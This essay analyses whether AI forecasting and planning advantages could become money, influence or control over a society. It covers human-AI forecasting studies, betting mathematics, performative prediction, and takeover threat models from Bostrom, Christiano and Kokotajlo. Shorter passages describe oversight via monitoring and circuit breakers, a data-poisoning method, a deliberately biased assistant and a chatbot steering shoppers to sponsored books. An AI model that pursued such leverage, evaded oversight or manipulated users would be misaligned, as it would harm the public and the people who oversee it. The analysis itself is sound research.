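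Small teams can afford much of the specialised work. Chandak and colleagues spent about $3,000 on their questions. Their final training run took about 1,000 hours of processor time, and all their experiments took about 20,000. At an assumed rental price of $3 an hour, that is $3,000 for the final run and $60,000 for all the experiments. In the autumn 2025 survey, bots' scores barely correlated (0.08) with how long their developers had worked on them.

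These teams still depend on general models that only a few companies can afford to train. If Metaculus's trend held, a company that used its best model privately for a year before releasing it would lead by about 11 points, as much as the best scaffold added in autumn 2025. Outsiders could build better scaffolds during that year, but the company could too.

A company could gain a similar advantage in persuasion from secret training methods. But the Llama result suggests that people with little money could also turn a freely available model into a strong persuader, without the safeguards that companies put on their own products.

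## Does the gap remain when people use AI themselves?

People who use AI usually do better than people who don't. But in experiments, a person with AI does worse on average than the better of the two working alone. Where the AI is clearly the better forecaster, adding human judgement has often lowered accuracy. People can avoid that loss by copying the AI's answer, so people who use AI but make the final decision themselves can match an AI acting alone if their system is equally good and they know when to defer to it.

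### The argument from aided humans

Barak and Edelman argue that AI should be compared with people who use AI themselves. They divide goals by how soon someone can judge the result. Winning a chess game, designing a bridge and picking shares for next week are short-term goals, while raising a company's value over a decade is a long-term one. An AI with long-term goals would have to outdo people who already have AI systems with short-term goals for engineering, research and security.

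The first of the argument's two premises is that people can build powerful short-term tools without also building long-term agents. Barak and Edelman support this partly with an argument about training. Suppose an AI learns from a reward that comes only at the end of a task, and each step has a 1 per cent chance of leading to a dead end. The AI would reach the reward in about 37 per cent of attempts at a 100-step task, but in only about one in 23,000 attempts at a 1,000-step task. Developers therefore have good reason to train on short tasks.

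Barak and Edelman expect a system trained this way to stick to the short task. GPT-3, for instance, learned to predict one word at a time. It did not write "blah" again and again, which could have raised its total score over a long text because the next "blah" is easy to predict after ten or so repetitions.

Kosoy replied that training for short-term success can still produce a system with long-term goals, much as evolution selected for reproduction and produced people with many other aims. GPT-3 is weak evidence against this because it was far simpler than today's agents. The distinction between tools and agents has also become less clear since Barak and Edelman wrote in 2022. The Claude agents that Anthropic assigned to work on AI supervision designed their own experiments, although people chose how to score the results.

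The other premise is that people can check work they could not have produced. Science took thousands of years to arrive at quantum mechanics, yet undergraduates learn it. Barak and Edelman imagine a human chief executive who accepts an AI adviser's suggestion only if the AI can explain how it would improve something measurable, such as market share. An AI chief executive might instead propose a plan like a queen sacrifice in chess that only a huge tree of moves and replies could justify. Barak and Edelman doubt that such elaborate plans work, and they think company boards would be unlikely to trust them.

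Checking works very well for a mathematical proof written in Lean and much less well for a forecast. If an AI gives an event a 70 per cent chance, nobody can tell from that one case whether the forecast was good, even once the outcome is known. Users have to rely on the system's record, and no AI system has a record on ten-year questions. The premise is therefore weakest for the long-term decisions that Barak and Edelman most want people to keep.

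In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor reach the same comparison, but start from their view that people get their power mainly from technology. They expect a growing share of human work to consist of telling AI systems what to do and overseeing them. People would audit systems before use, monitor them for unusual behaviour and install circuit breakers that halt them automatically at a set limit. They wouldn't approve every action, because Narayanan and Kapoor think this would turn into rubber-stamping or lose out to less careful competitors.

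Narayanan and Kapoor think commercial pressure will push firms in this direction, because poorly controlled AI makes too many costly mistakes. Their example is self-driving cars, where Waymo had a strong safety culture and outlasted the more aggressive Cruise and Uber. This gives their view some support, but the example covers only a few companies, and a car crash is much easier to notice than a bad business strategy.

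### The difficulty of saying what you want

Kosoy also objected that people often cannot tell a short-term tool exactly what to do. She imagined people using short-term AI systems to fight a cyberwar against a long-term AI. Each step of the defence might be a short-term task, but someone would have to define "prevent hacking" precisely enough for a tool to pursue it.

Barak answered that hacking is fairly well defined, since experts already catalogue and score security flaws, and anyone can test whether an attack works. Kosoy accepted that hacking was a poor example for her case, but pointed out that completely specifying how a realistic program should behave would take enormous effort, and that a proof based on that specification would not cover a flaw in the hardware. She thought the problem was much worse in other fields, such as defence against biological attack, where it is unclear how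 anyone would verify that the defences are foolproof.

Some experts needed months to work out what to ask AlphaEvolve for, which supports Kosoy's general point. Narayanan and Kapoor think this difficulty will continue to create work for people. However, if writing instructions becomes the slowest part of a job, a firm can save time by letting the AI choose its own intermediate goals. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that firms will always be tempted to do this, but expect the added safety risks to hold them back.

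### Picking successful start-ups

*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) tested whether human judgement improves an AI's business forecasts. Forecasters predicted which of 30 US technology projects then raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter would raise the most. Csaszar and his colleagues collected all the forecasts over three days in autumn 2025 and published them before anyone knew the results.

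Each language model read anonymous summaries of about 500 words and compared every pair of the 30 projects twice, once in each order, for a total of 870 comparisons. The researchers turned each model's choices into a ranking. They also divided the comparisons among 346 managers and combined their answers into one ranking. Three investors with business-school training ranked all 30 projects on paper, without AI, while being filmed.

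The table shows how closely each ranking matched the actual one. A correlation of 1 is a perfect match, and guessing would produce 0 on average.

| Ranking | Correlation with the result | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model | 0.74 | 79% |
| Gemini combined with the best investor | 0.67 | – |
| Best investor | 0.45 | 67% |
| 346 managers together | 0.19 | 56% |
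| Weakest investor | 0.04 | 52% |

Adding the best investor's ranking to Gemini's lowered the correlation from 0.74 to 0.67. Csaszar and colleagues call this an "augmentation trap", in which a firm loses accuracy by having a person adjust a more accurate model's forecasts.

The result is weaker than that phrase suggests. With only 30 projects, even the much larger gap between Gemini and the best investor was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.063). Gemini was also the best of about 20 models on these projects, so luck probably contributed to its lead. A firm would have had to pick it in advance, and the order of the models changed considerably on a second set of 26 projects. The combined ranking still did about as well as some versions of GPT-5.

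The investor and Gemini also worked separately. The researchers merged the two rankings after both were finished, so the investor had no chance to question Gemini's reasoning or defer to it.

The managers did much better on a measure closer to what investors care about. Their five favourite projects raised 85 per cent as much as the actual top five, compared with 50 per cent for the best investor's favourites and between 83 and 89 per cent for several models' favourites. This measure depends on very few projects, because one project raised about 40 per cent of the top five's total. But it shows that people can be poor at ranking a whole list and still good at picking the few projects that raise the most.

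### When a weaker forecaster still helps

As Alur and colleagues found when they combined AI forecasts with market prices, a less accurate forecaster can improve a better one. Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, work out when this happens for the Brier score. If the better forecast is g, the weaker one is f and the outcome is y, the best weight to give the weaker forecast is:

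−E[(f − g)(g − y)] ÷ E[(f − g)²]

where E stands for the average over many questions. The weight is positive only if the weaker forecaster tends to disagree in the right direction, giving a lower probability when the better forecast is too high and a higher one when it is too low.

The same reasoning applies when a person and an AI estimate a number, such as next year's sales. Suppose neither is biased and the person's typical error is 1.5 times the AI's. Giving the person's estimate some weight improves accuracy if the correlation between their errors is below 0.67 (1 ÷ 1.5). But a plain average of the two is more accurate than the AI alone only if the correlation is below 0.25. A firm that gives its staff and its AI equal weight could therefore lose accuracy even though its staff know something useful.

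Tiwari and colleagues tested whether adding less accurate AI models could improve forecasts from markets, crowds and statistical models. On 4,974 questions, the best AI model had a Brier score of 0.095, compared with 0.076 for the existing forecasts (lower is better). Combining the AI models with the existing forecasts improved the score to 0.073. On 1,173 later questions, the gain was about the same size but could have been due to chance.

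When Tiwari and colleagues showed the AI the existing forecast first, the AI added about half as much value, presumably because it repeated some of what the forecast already contained. People who see an AI's forecast first may likewise repeat some of it, so an organisation that wants its staff to add something should probably ask for their forecasts before showing them the AI's.

### Forecasters with AI assistants

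In an early experiment, an AI assistant helped ordinary forecasters. In *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024), Schoenegger, Park and colleagues asked 991 people to forecast six quantities about five weeks ahead, such as the rouble's exchange rate and the number of commercial flights on 31 December 2023. Two groups could consult GPT-4 Turbo. A control group had a weaker model that was told not to make forecasts. The groups with GPT-4 Turbo had errors 24 to 28 per cent smaller than the control group's.

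One of those two groups used an assistant that the researchers had told to be overconfident and ignore base rates. It helped about as much as the one with good instructions. When asked directly, the biased assistant overestimated the number of migrants who would cross the Mediterranean by 471 per cent, yet the people who used it did no worse on that question than the control group. They seem to have ignored the absurd figure, which mildly supports the idea that people can check an AI's work, though subtler mistakes would be harder to catch.

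Schoenegger and colleagues mainly compared people who had different assistants, so their result does not show whether people improved on the AI's own forecasts. *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (Ming, 2026) tested this in a pilot study with 77 people in Berkeley, California, and 30 live Polymarket questions.

| Forecaster | People | Brier score (lower is better) |
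|---|---|---|
| People without AI | 35 | 0.147 |
| People who mostly adopted the AI's answer | 24 | 0.104 |
| People who used AI to confirm an earlier guess | 9 | 0.317 |
| People who reasoned back and forth with the AI | 9 | 0.038 |
| Four AI models alone, on average | – | 0.055 |
| Polymarket price | – | 0.035 |

The 42 people with AI scored about 0.136 on average, only slightly better than people without it and far worse than the AI models alone. Nine of the 42 beat all four models. Those who used AI to confirm a guess, also nine people, would have done better by always answering 0.5.

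Ming's study is weak evidence that some people can reliably improve on AI forecasts, though it is a reason to test whether they can. Ming grouped people afterwards by how they had worked, so the table cannot show that a way of working caused a good score. The people classed as adopting the AI's answer had a much larger error than even the weakest model (0.071), so they cannot simply have copied it. Ming also excluded one participant with a Brier score of −0.005, which suggests a mistake in the data because a squared error cannot be negative.

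### What hundreds of experiments show on average

Broader evidence comes from experiments where people worked with AI on all kinds of tasks. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) combined 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI scored 0.53 standard deviations higher than people alone. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI would beat about 70 per cent of people without it.

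Only 171 of the results came from experiments that also tested the AI alone. In those, people working with AI scored 0.35 standard deviations below the better of the person alone and the AI alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), an earlier review by the same researchers which covered mostly older kinds of AI, found a gap of 0.23. The two reviews share almost no studies, so their agreement makes the pattern more believable.

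The comparison is slightly unfair to the combinations, because each is measured against the better of two scores, picked after seeing both, and the better score is often partly luck. In the 2026 review, AI agents also did nearly all the work, from finding papers to extracting numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. Neither problem seems likely to explain a loss this large in both reviews, because the first is small and the 2024 review wasn't automated in this way.

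Results varied widely between experiments. Combinations did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that other features of those experiments may explain this. But the finding fits the arithmetic above, since a person who does a separate part of the job has less opportunity to spoil the AI's part.

None of these studies ran Barak and Edelman's contest between a human-led firm with AI advisers and a firm run entirely by AI. Researchers could run a small version in a simulated business such as the one in Vending-Bench, with people and their AI advisers competing against AI systems over months of simulated trading.

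### Chess teams of a person and a program

In advanced chess, a person and a chess program play as a team. In the 1990s and 2000s, these teams consistently beat programs playing alone. Barak and Edelman note that there seem to have been no major advanced chess tournaments since AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned by playing against itself, led to a jump in the strength of chess programs. They presume that the human player had become superfluous. Narayanan and Kapoor also accept that a person in such a team can now do little better than defer to the program.

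The lack of tournaments is indirect evidence, since organisers may have had other reasons to stop holding them. But simple arithmetic shows how a person's contribution can disappear even if they play as well as ever. Suppose a player corrects half of a program's mistakes and wrongly changes 2 per cent of its good moves.

| Program's mistakes per 100 moves | Mistakes the player corrects | Good moves the player spoils |
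|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.98 |

The player improves the weaker program but makes the stronger one worse. To keep helping as the program improved, the player would have to spoil far fewer of its good moves, which means overruling it less and less often.

A chess player can match a program by copying its every move. People may have more to add in forecasting, because a diplomat or a sales manager may know things that no AI has read, whereas a chess player and a program both see the whole board. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that much of what organisations know is never written down. The start-up study could not test this advantage, because everyone read the same summaries.

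### Accuracy, goals and the authority to stop

The experiments suggest that people add less accuracy as AI improves, unless they have information the AI lacks or do a different part of the work. The experiments measure almost nothing besides accuracy, but people may also contribute by choosing goals and having the authority to stop an AI.

In all these experiments, the researchers chose the goal beforehand, such as a low Brier score or a correct ranking. Csaszar and colleagues suggest that where AI judges better than people, people may contribute most by framing the question, gathering the information and acting on the answer. AI might eventually become better than people at turning a vague wish into precise instructions, but accuracy tests can't determine whether a town should want lower taxes or a new hospital.

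A person doesn't need to be more accurate than an AI to have the authority to stop it, just as a patient can refuse an operation without knowing more than the surgeon. None of the experiments tested how well people use such authority. The chess arithmetic suggests that they would often use it wrongly with a very reliable system. In the example with one mistake per 100 moves, the player makes about four needless changes for every mistake caught. If these were decisions to stop an AI's actions, keeping the person would still be worthwhile whenever a missed mistake does more than about four times as much harm as a needless stop. That condition would be much easier to meet in a nuclear power station than in an online shop. Whether organisations would keep giving people that authority is a separate question from accuracy.

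## How does better prediction become money or influence?

People can make money from better forecasts by betting on them, selling them or making better decisions with them. Betting profits are soon limited, because each market can absorb only so much money and rivals can buy similar forecasts. Influence depends partly on accuracy, but also on how many people see a forecast or recommendation and how easily they could switch to another source.

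### How a small edge grows

Suppose a contract costs 60 cents and pays $1 if an event happens, and a forecaster correctly puts the chance at 65 per cent. Staking everything would bring the highest expected profit on a single bet, but the first loss would leave the forecaster with nothing. The Kelly rule gives the stake that makes wealth grow fastest over many bets. Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, write the share of wealth to stake as:

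(p − b) ÷ (1 − b)

Here p is the forecast and b is the price, so the stake is 0.05 ÷ 0.40, or 12.5 per cent of wealth. A win multiplies wealth by 0.65 ÷ 0.60, or about 1.083, and a loss multiplies it by 0.35 ÷ 0.40, or 0.875. The average growth per bet is:

0.65 × ln(1.083) + 0.35 × ln(0.875) ≈ 0.0053

Wealth therefore grows by about 0.53 per cent a bet and doubles after about 131 independent bets. Doubling takes two and a half years at one bet a week, but less than seven weeks at 20 bets a week. So a machine that can research many questions quickly has an advantage even if its forecasts are no better than a person's.

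The rule is dangerous for an overconfident forecaster. Someone who put the chance at 75 per cent would be right that the contract was cheap, but would stake 37.5 per cent of their wealth and lose about 1.9 per cent a bet. Many traders protect themselves by staking only part of the Kelly amount. Beygelzimer and colleagues show that staking half the Kelly amount is the same as staking the full amount on a forecast halfway between one's own and the market's. The best blend in Bridgewater's test gave the AI about one-third of the weight, which corresponds to staking about a third of the Kelly amount for the AI's own forecast.

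With more than two possible outcomes, even a forecaster who is more accurate than the market can lose money this way. Gu, Kagan and colleagues (2026), in *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?*, give this example:

| | Outcome A | Outcome B | Outcome C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market price | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| Forecast | 64% | 32% | 4% |
| True chance | 10% | 10% | 80% |

The forecaster has a better expected Brier score than the market, but would lose 28 cents per dollar on average by betting with the Kelly rule. The rule puts 64 cents of each dollar on outcome A, and those contracts are worth only 8 cents.

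Gu and colleagues propose a safer rule based on the Brier score, which is to buy contracts in proportion to the gap between forecast and price. For a yes-or-no contract with true chance q, someone who buys 2(p − b) contracts can expect a profit of:

[(b − q)² − (p − q)²] + (p − b)² − the cost of moving the price

The part in square brackets is the forecaster's edge over the market in Brier score. The next part is never negative, so a forecaster who is less accurate than the market can still make money. If the forecaster has an edge and the market is liquid enough, the expected profit is positive.

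Gu and colleagues also used an AI forecaster to trade on Kalshi for a month, and they describe the results as encouraging but preliminary. One of the researchers works for Kalshi's research arm, and a month is too short to rule out luck.

### When trades move the price

The calculation of 131 bets assumes the trader can buy any number of contracts at 60 cents. On the largest exchanges, a buyer takes the cheapest offers first and then pays more. Suppose the price rises by one cent for every 1,000 contracts bought. A trader who buys until the price reaches 65 cents gets 5,000 contracts for $3,125 and can expect a profit of $125. Further purchases would lose money on average.

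Under the Kelly rule, a trader with $25 million would want to stake over $3 million, but could expect to make at most $125 in this market. A fee of two cents per contract would cut that to $45. Large profits therefore require many small markets or a few very large ones, where prices are usually harder to beat.

Bets also need to be independent. Suppose the trader stakes 12.5 per cent of their wealth on each of four contracts that all depend on who wins the same election. This amounts to a single bet of half their wealth, and a trader who kept doing it would lose about 5.4 per cent a round despite having the right probabilities. Bets on different events can also fail together. Top forecasters underestimated AI progress for several years in a row, so a trader who relied on them could have lost many bets for the same reason.

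### Why an edge shrinks as others buy it

When rivals have the same forecast, their bets push the price towards it. Beygelzimer and colleagues show that if every trader follows the Kelly rule and ignores their own effect on the price, the price equals the average of their forecasts, weighted by wealth. Suppose traders with half of the money correctly forecast a 65 per cent chance of an event, and the rest forecast 60 per cent. A contract that pays $1 if the event happens then costs 62.5 cents. At that price, the better forecasters need about 515 bets to double their money, compared with 131 at a price of 60 cents.

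The same thing happens if a single successful trader comes to hold half the money. Total gains are also limited, because traders can win only what others lose. Someone who starts with 1 per cent of the money in a closed market can multiply it by at most 100. Real markets attract new money, so the limit is less strict, but a forecaster still needs other people to bet on the wrong side.

Some of the profit from better prediction can persist. In *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980), Grossman and Stiglitz pointed out that if prices already reflected all information, nobody could profit from gathering it, so nobody would pay to gather it. They concluded that prices only partly reflect what informed traders know, which leaves those traders enough profit to cover the cost of their research.

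Cheaper forecasts make it profitable to correct smaller pricing errors. In the example where each 1,000 contracts move the price by a cent, correcting an error of e cents earns 5e² dollars. A $500 forecast is therefore profitable only if it reveals an error of more than 10 cents. Alexander paid $8 for a forecast from FutureSearch, which an error of 1.3 cents would cover. AI could therefore make markets much more accurate while making it harder for any one AI owner to profit. The largest profits would go to people with information or methods that others could not buy.

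Rival firms are already buying AI forecasts. A co-founder of Preseen told Hürriyet Daily News that hedge funds are the quickest buyers and that AI systems will soon dominate prediction markets. He sells such systems, so he has an interest in saying this.

### Money from better decisions

Firms can also gain from forecasts without trading on them. Suppose closing a port for a day costs $1 million and prevents the $5 million of damage a storm would otherwise do. The port should close whenever the chance of a storm is above 20 per cent. A forecast that correctly raises the estimated chance from 15 to 30 per cent saves $500,000 on average, but one that raises it from 40 to 70 per cent saves nothing, because the port would have closed anyway.

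Competitors cannot remove this gain by buying the same forecast, because the port still avoids the damage. The gain also depends on what the buyer controls, so a storm forecast is worth far more to the owner of ten ports than to the owner of one.

Mantic has worked for the British government, and it gives a large American company scenarios for how regulation in its industry might develop. These scenarios may save the company money by helping it prepare for new regulations, and if it can lobby lawmakers, they may also help it influence those regulations.

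### Forecasts that change what happens

Unlike a forecast of a storm's path, a traffic forecast can change what it predicts, because drivers who hear that a road is clear may fill it. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that any authoritative economic forecast would change the economy and so invalidate itself. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) explains how later economists showed that an accurate public forecast is often possible.

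Suppose drivers see a forecast of the percentage of them who will use a bridge, and the actual percentage is 80 minus 0.6 times the forecast. If the forecast is 80 per cent, only 32 per cent use the bridge. If it is 50 per cent, 50 per cent use it and the forecast comes true. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, proved in 1954 that a forecast that comes true exists whenever small changes in the forecast cause only small changes in behaviour. There may be no such forecast if people react abruptly. For example, if all drivers take the bridge when the forecast is below 50 per cent and all avoid it otherwise, every public forecast will be wrong.

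Sometimes more than one forecast can come true. If depositors trust a forecaster, they will probably leave their money in a bank when told that nearly everyone will do so, but may rush to withdraw it when told that nearly everyone will withdraw. Either forecast would be accurate, so a forecaster whom enough people trust could choose the outcome without being any better at predicting it.

Juan Perdomo and colleagues brought this problem into machine learning in 2020 under the name performative prediction, which means a prediction that changes the behaviour it predicts. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split a model's error after release into two parts:

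error after release = error if people did not react + change in error because they react

A developer can reduce prediction error by learning from data or by steering people towards more predictable behaviour. For example, a video service can learn what its viewers like, or it can encourage habits that make their next choice easier to predict.

Perdomo and colleagues also studied what happens when a developer keeps retraining a model on the behaviour it causes. Under certain mathematical conditions, the model stabilises as long as people do not react too strongly. In the bridge example, if each day's forecast is the previous day's traffic, the forecasts run 80, 32, 61 and 44 per cent, getting closer to 50 each time. If each one-point change in the forecast moved traffic by more than a point, the swings would grow.

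A model that has stabilised can still be a bad one. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) proves that a predictor can pass strict calibration tests on outcomes it influences and still have the highest possible loss. A forecaster who caused a bank run by predicting it would also have an excellent record, even though depositors would lose money.

Useful predictions can also look inaccurate. Schools in Wisconsin use a system that predicts which pupils are likely to drop out. If teachers use the predictions to help those pupils stay, some of the predictions will turn out wrong and the system's Brier score will get worse.

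### When people respond to a plan

Even a secret forecast can fail once someone acts on it. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), the economist Robert Lucas argued that patterns in past behaviour may disappear when a government changes its policy, because people adjust. The standard example is the old tendency for unemployment to be low when inflation was high. If a government deliberately raised inflation to create jobs, workers and firms would come to expect it and raise wages and prices to match, and the extra jobs would disappear.

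More data from before the policy change may not help, because they show how people behaved under the old policy. Economists who followed Lucas therefore tried to model people's goals and constraints, which should change less than their habits. But Hardt and Mendler-Dünner warn that models of perfectly rational people often predict sudden jumps in behaviour that do not occur. An AI that could model many different kinds of people might do better, but AI systems are weak on conditional questions, which is a reason to doubt this.

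A large online platform can try a change on a random 1 per cent of its users and see how they react before applying it to everyone. A government can rarely do this with interest rates or a war. A platform with a mediocre model and millions of users may therefore learn more about how to steer people than a better forecaster who cannot run experiments.

Prediction is hardest when each side is trying to predict the other. Morgenstern's example was Sherlock Holmes, who flees by train towards Dover and can get off early at Canterbury. His enemy Moriarty follows and must also choose a station. If Moriarty expects Holmes to get off early, Holmes should stay on, but Moriarty may expect that as well.

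John von Neumann and Morgenstern solved the problem in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944). With the payoffs they assumed, Holmes should choose at random, with a 60 per cent chance of getting off at Canterbury. Moriarty then does equally well at either station, so he would gain nothing by understanding Holmes's mind better.

An AI system would have the same difficulty against a rival that chose at random with the right odds. Most people and organisations don't do this. They have habits, and a government cannot easily set its budget at random. Leela's games without some of its pieces showed that a strong planner can gain a lot from an opponent's predictable mistakes.

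### Measuring the power to steer people

Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, propose a way to measure how far a firm can change people's behaviour. They consider every change the firm could make to its system and find the one that would affect people most. The firm's performative power is the average size of that effect:

P = max over changes f of (1/N) × Σ E[distance between z(u) and z_f(u)]

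Here N is the number of people, z(u) is what person u does now, and z_f(u) is what they would do after change f. If the distance is 1 when someone buys a different product and 0 when they don't, a firm that could change 30 out of 100 purchases has a performative power of 0.3.

Hardt and colleagues prove that a firm with low performative power, meaning little ability to change people's behaviour, can do little better than fit its predictions to their current behaviour. In their economic model, a monopoly has the most power, especially if it can treat each user differently. Two competing firms have none if their services are perfect substitutes, because users lose nothing by switching. This would be true even if both firms predicted behaviour extremely well.

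Two of the same researchers later helped measure this power in online search. For *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) built a browser extension that randomly rearranged search results before users saw them. From September 2023 to January 2024, they collected 45,625 usable clicks, almost all on Google, from 85 people.

| Change to the page | Clicks lost by the affected result |
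|---|---|
| First result moves down one place | 44% |
| First result moves down two places | About 63% |
| Second result moves down one place | 39% |
| Google shows ads and shopping boxes | 44% |
| First result moves down one place and Google shows ads and shopping boxes | 66% |

Moving the first result down one place cut the share of searches in which people clicked on it from 43 to 24 per cent. The last two rows cover only searches where Google normally shows a shopping box, about 3 per cent of the total, and compare the page with and without those features.

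The researchers recruited the participants personally, so the sample was not representative, and clicking on a link is a small decision. Still, the European Commission had found a similar effect in the United Kingdom when a result moved down two places. The Commission had investigated Google for favouring its own shopping service and fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion in 2017.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner use the experiment to estimate how much of a rival shopping site's traffic Google could influence. They suppose that 80 per cent of the site's search traffic comes from Google, and that 70 per cent of that arrives while the site is in the top two results. They also reduce the 66 per cent effect by a fifth to allow for the weaker effect in second place:

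0.80 × 0.70 × 0.80 × 0.66 ≈ 0.30

Google could then influence about 30 per cent of the traffic. They call this a conservative estimate, but it depends on the assumed shares.

Swapping two links takes no forecasting skill, so most of the effect in this experiment comes from Google's market position. Whichever result came first got the most clicks on average. But accuracy also mattered, because Google's first choice got more clicks in the top place than its second or third choice did there. Over time, accurate results may also attract the users who give a search engine that market position.

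AI assistants could gain the same kind of power if people relied on one to choose products or news. The chatbot that led many shoppers to sponsored books is an early example. The power would be much smaller if people could easily switch assistants, and larger if their assistant held years of personal records they could not take with them.

People can sometimes steer the system in return. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a theorem about groups that add a rare signal to their data, such as a hidden mark in their videos, so that a platform learns to favour it. If 1 per cent of users do this and the signal otherwise appears in one case in 10,000, the platform's model will give the result they want at least 99 per cent of the time. This assumes that the platform learns from the data without noticing the campaign.

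### Knowledge that nobody has collected

The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in "The Use of Knowledge in Society" (1945) that no central planner could know enough to direct a whole economy. He was responding to a debate in which Oskar Lange had proposed a planning board that would set prices by trial and error, raising them when goods ran short and lowering them when there was a surplus.

*Crowd Capital in Governance Contexts* (2017) quotes Hayek's description of useful knowledge as "dispersed bits of incomplete and frequently contradictory knowledge". For example, a shopkeeper may know which supplier is likely to deliver late without having written it down. According to *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (2026), Hayek also thought that conditions change too quickly for a central planner to react in time. Market prices help because they summarise what many people know. When tin becomes scarce,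 its price rises, and manufacturers use less of it without needing to know why.

*Computational foundations of the human world* (2026) describes a long tradition of economists who thought that markets solve problems too large for a central planner to compute. AI may make those calculations possible, but it cannot use facts that nobody has given it.

Simulations can easily miss this difference. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (2026) compares simulated central and decentralised planning, but gives the central planner direct access to the economy's production methods, capacities and labour needs. Success in such a test would show that the planner can calculate well once it has this knowledge, but Hayek mainly doubted that a planner could get the knowledge.

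A possible reply to Hayek is that much more of this knowledge is now recorded. Sensors can report a shop's stock by the minute, and satellites can show how crops are growing. An AI agent could also ask the shopkeeper about suppliers and pass on the answer. This weakens his points about speed and unwritten knowledge, perhaps considerably.

AI does less to overcome people's reasons to hide what they know. Hayek wrote that a person's knowledge can be used only if that person makes the decisions that depend on it or actively cooperates in making them. A supplier has good reason to conceal its true costs if it expects a buyer's AI to use them against it in bargaining. Some knowledge also doesn't exist until people make a choice. For example, they may not know what they would pay for a new product until they can buy it.

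Central direction could also reduce what a society learns. *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025) argues that markets and science improve because many people try different things and adapt to the results. If everyone followed the same AI adviser, society would have fewer independent attempts to learn from, and the adviser's mistakes would be harder to notice.

Nobody appears to have measured how much local knowledge AI systems can now collect. A retail chain could test this by having an AI use only the company's records to order stock for some randomly chosen branches, while managers with the same AI order for the others. If the managers' branches did no better, the records would probably contain most of the local knowledge that matters for ordering.

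The effect of AI agents would also depend on whom they work for. A baker's agent that keeps the baker's records private helps the baker use local knowledge without sharing it. If one company ran the agents for thousands of bakers and could read all their records, it would see more of the trade than any planner did in 1945.

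## When would such an advantage amount to control over a society?

A company that ran AI agents for thousands of bakers might know their trade better than any baker does. But the bakers could still change supplier, sue the company or ask parliament to break it up. The company would control the trade only if it kept getting its way even after they tried these remedies.

Better prediction and planning could bring control over a whole society, but no company or government appears to be close to it. In late 2026, a developer's lead over its nearest rivals usually lasts weeks or months. The more worrying trends are that organisations are giving AI agents more work and that these agents are getting better at breaking into computer systems.

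### What counts as control

Control here means the lasting ability to set outcomes for a society despite organised opposition. A search engine with a lot of performative power can move customers from one shop to another, but it doesn't control a society if a court can order it to stop.

Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage is a higher bar than control over one society because it covers the whole world. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that what it takes to gain such an advantage also changes over time. A technology that would have conquered the world in the year 1000 might be useless for that today. Domination may also take much more than the power to destroy. For example, a country with nuclear weapons can destroy a nuclear-armed rival's cities but cannot set the rival's taxes. Domination may also require safety from any present or future attack.

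An AI system could cause a catastrophe without gaining control. If it launched an attack that killed most people and destroyed the computers it ran on, it would control nothing afterwards.

### A sudden lead

In Bostrom's route, one project pulls so far ahead that nobody can stop it:

1. A project builds an AI system that is good at AI research.
2. The system improves itself faster than rivals can copy it, so the lead grows.
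3. The project, or the system itself, turns the lead into military, economic or political strength.
4. It uses that strength to stop anyone else from catching up.

The argument depends most on speed. *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014), a reading-group discussion of Bostrom's book, includes an estimate that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano replied that even this would give the team only a modest share of world output (10,000 times a billion dollars is $10 trillion). A 1,000-fold increase would leave it smaller than the world's armed forces.

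Christiano also thought that governments would be more likely to confiscate a dominant firm's assets than to let it steal everyone else's. He accepted that a very fast and unexpected change could produce a decisive strategic advantage. If AI research suddenly became the most valuable activity in the world, a company with 0.01 per cent of the world's resources might then hold 90 per cent. Without such a change, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional.

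Another participant objected that a project would not need most of the world's output, since an advantage over the world's armies might be enough. Situational Awareness' *The Free World Must Prevail* similarly argues that a country's lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as the US-led coalition's advantage over Iraq in 1991, when the coalition destroyed more than 3,000 tanks and lost 31.

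The Gulf War shows how a moderate technological lead can win battles, but the coalition did not take control of Iraq and left Saddam Hussein in power. A US-led force overthrew him within weeks in 2003, then fought an insurgency for years. An AI-equipped army might do better if its machines could also police and administer the country, but that would require much more of them than winning the war.

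### Why faster progress shortens a lead

In AI Impacts' *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued that a decisive advantage could arise without a sudden jump. He considered a world in which AI changes the economy as the Industrial Revolution did, but 10 to 100 times faster. He thought a technological lead of 30 years had probably been enough for domination in the industrial era, so a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should be enough in this faster world, and leads of that length are fairly common.

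Kokotajlo later withdrew the argument. He explained in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Roughly:

lead in years = ideas that only the leader has ÷ ideas its rival gains each year

Suppose the leader has 300 secret ideas and its rival gains 100 ideas a year, so the lead is three years. If progress everywhere becomes ten times faster, the rival gains 1,000 ideas a year, and the same 300 secrets give a lead of less than four months. To stay three years ahead, the leader would need 3,000 secret ideas, which would have been a 30-year lead at the old pace.

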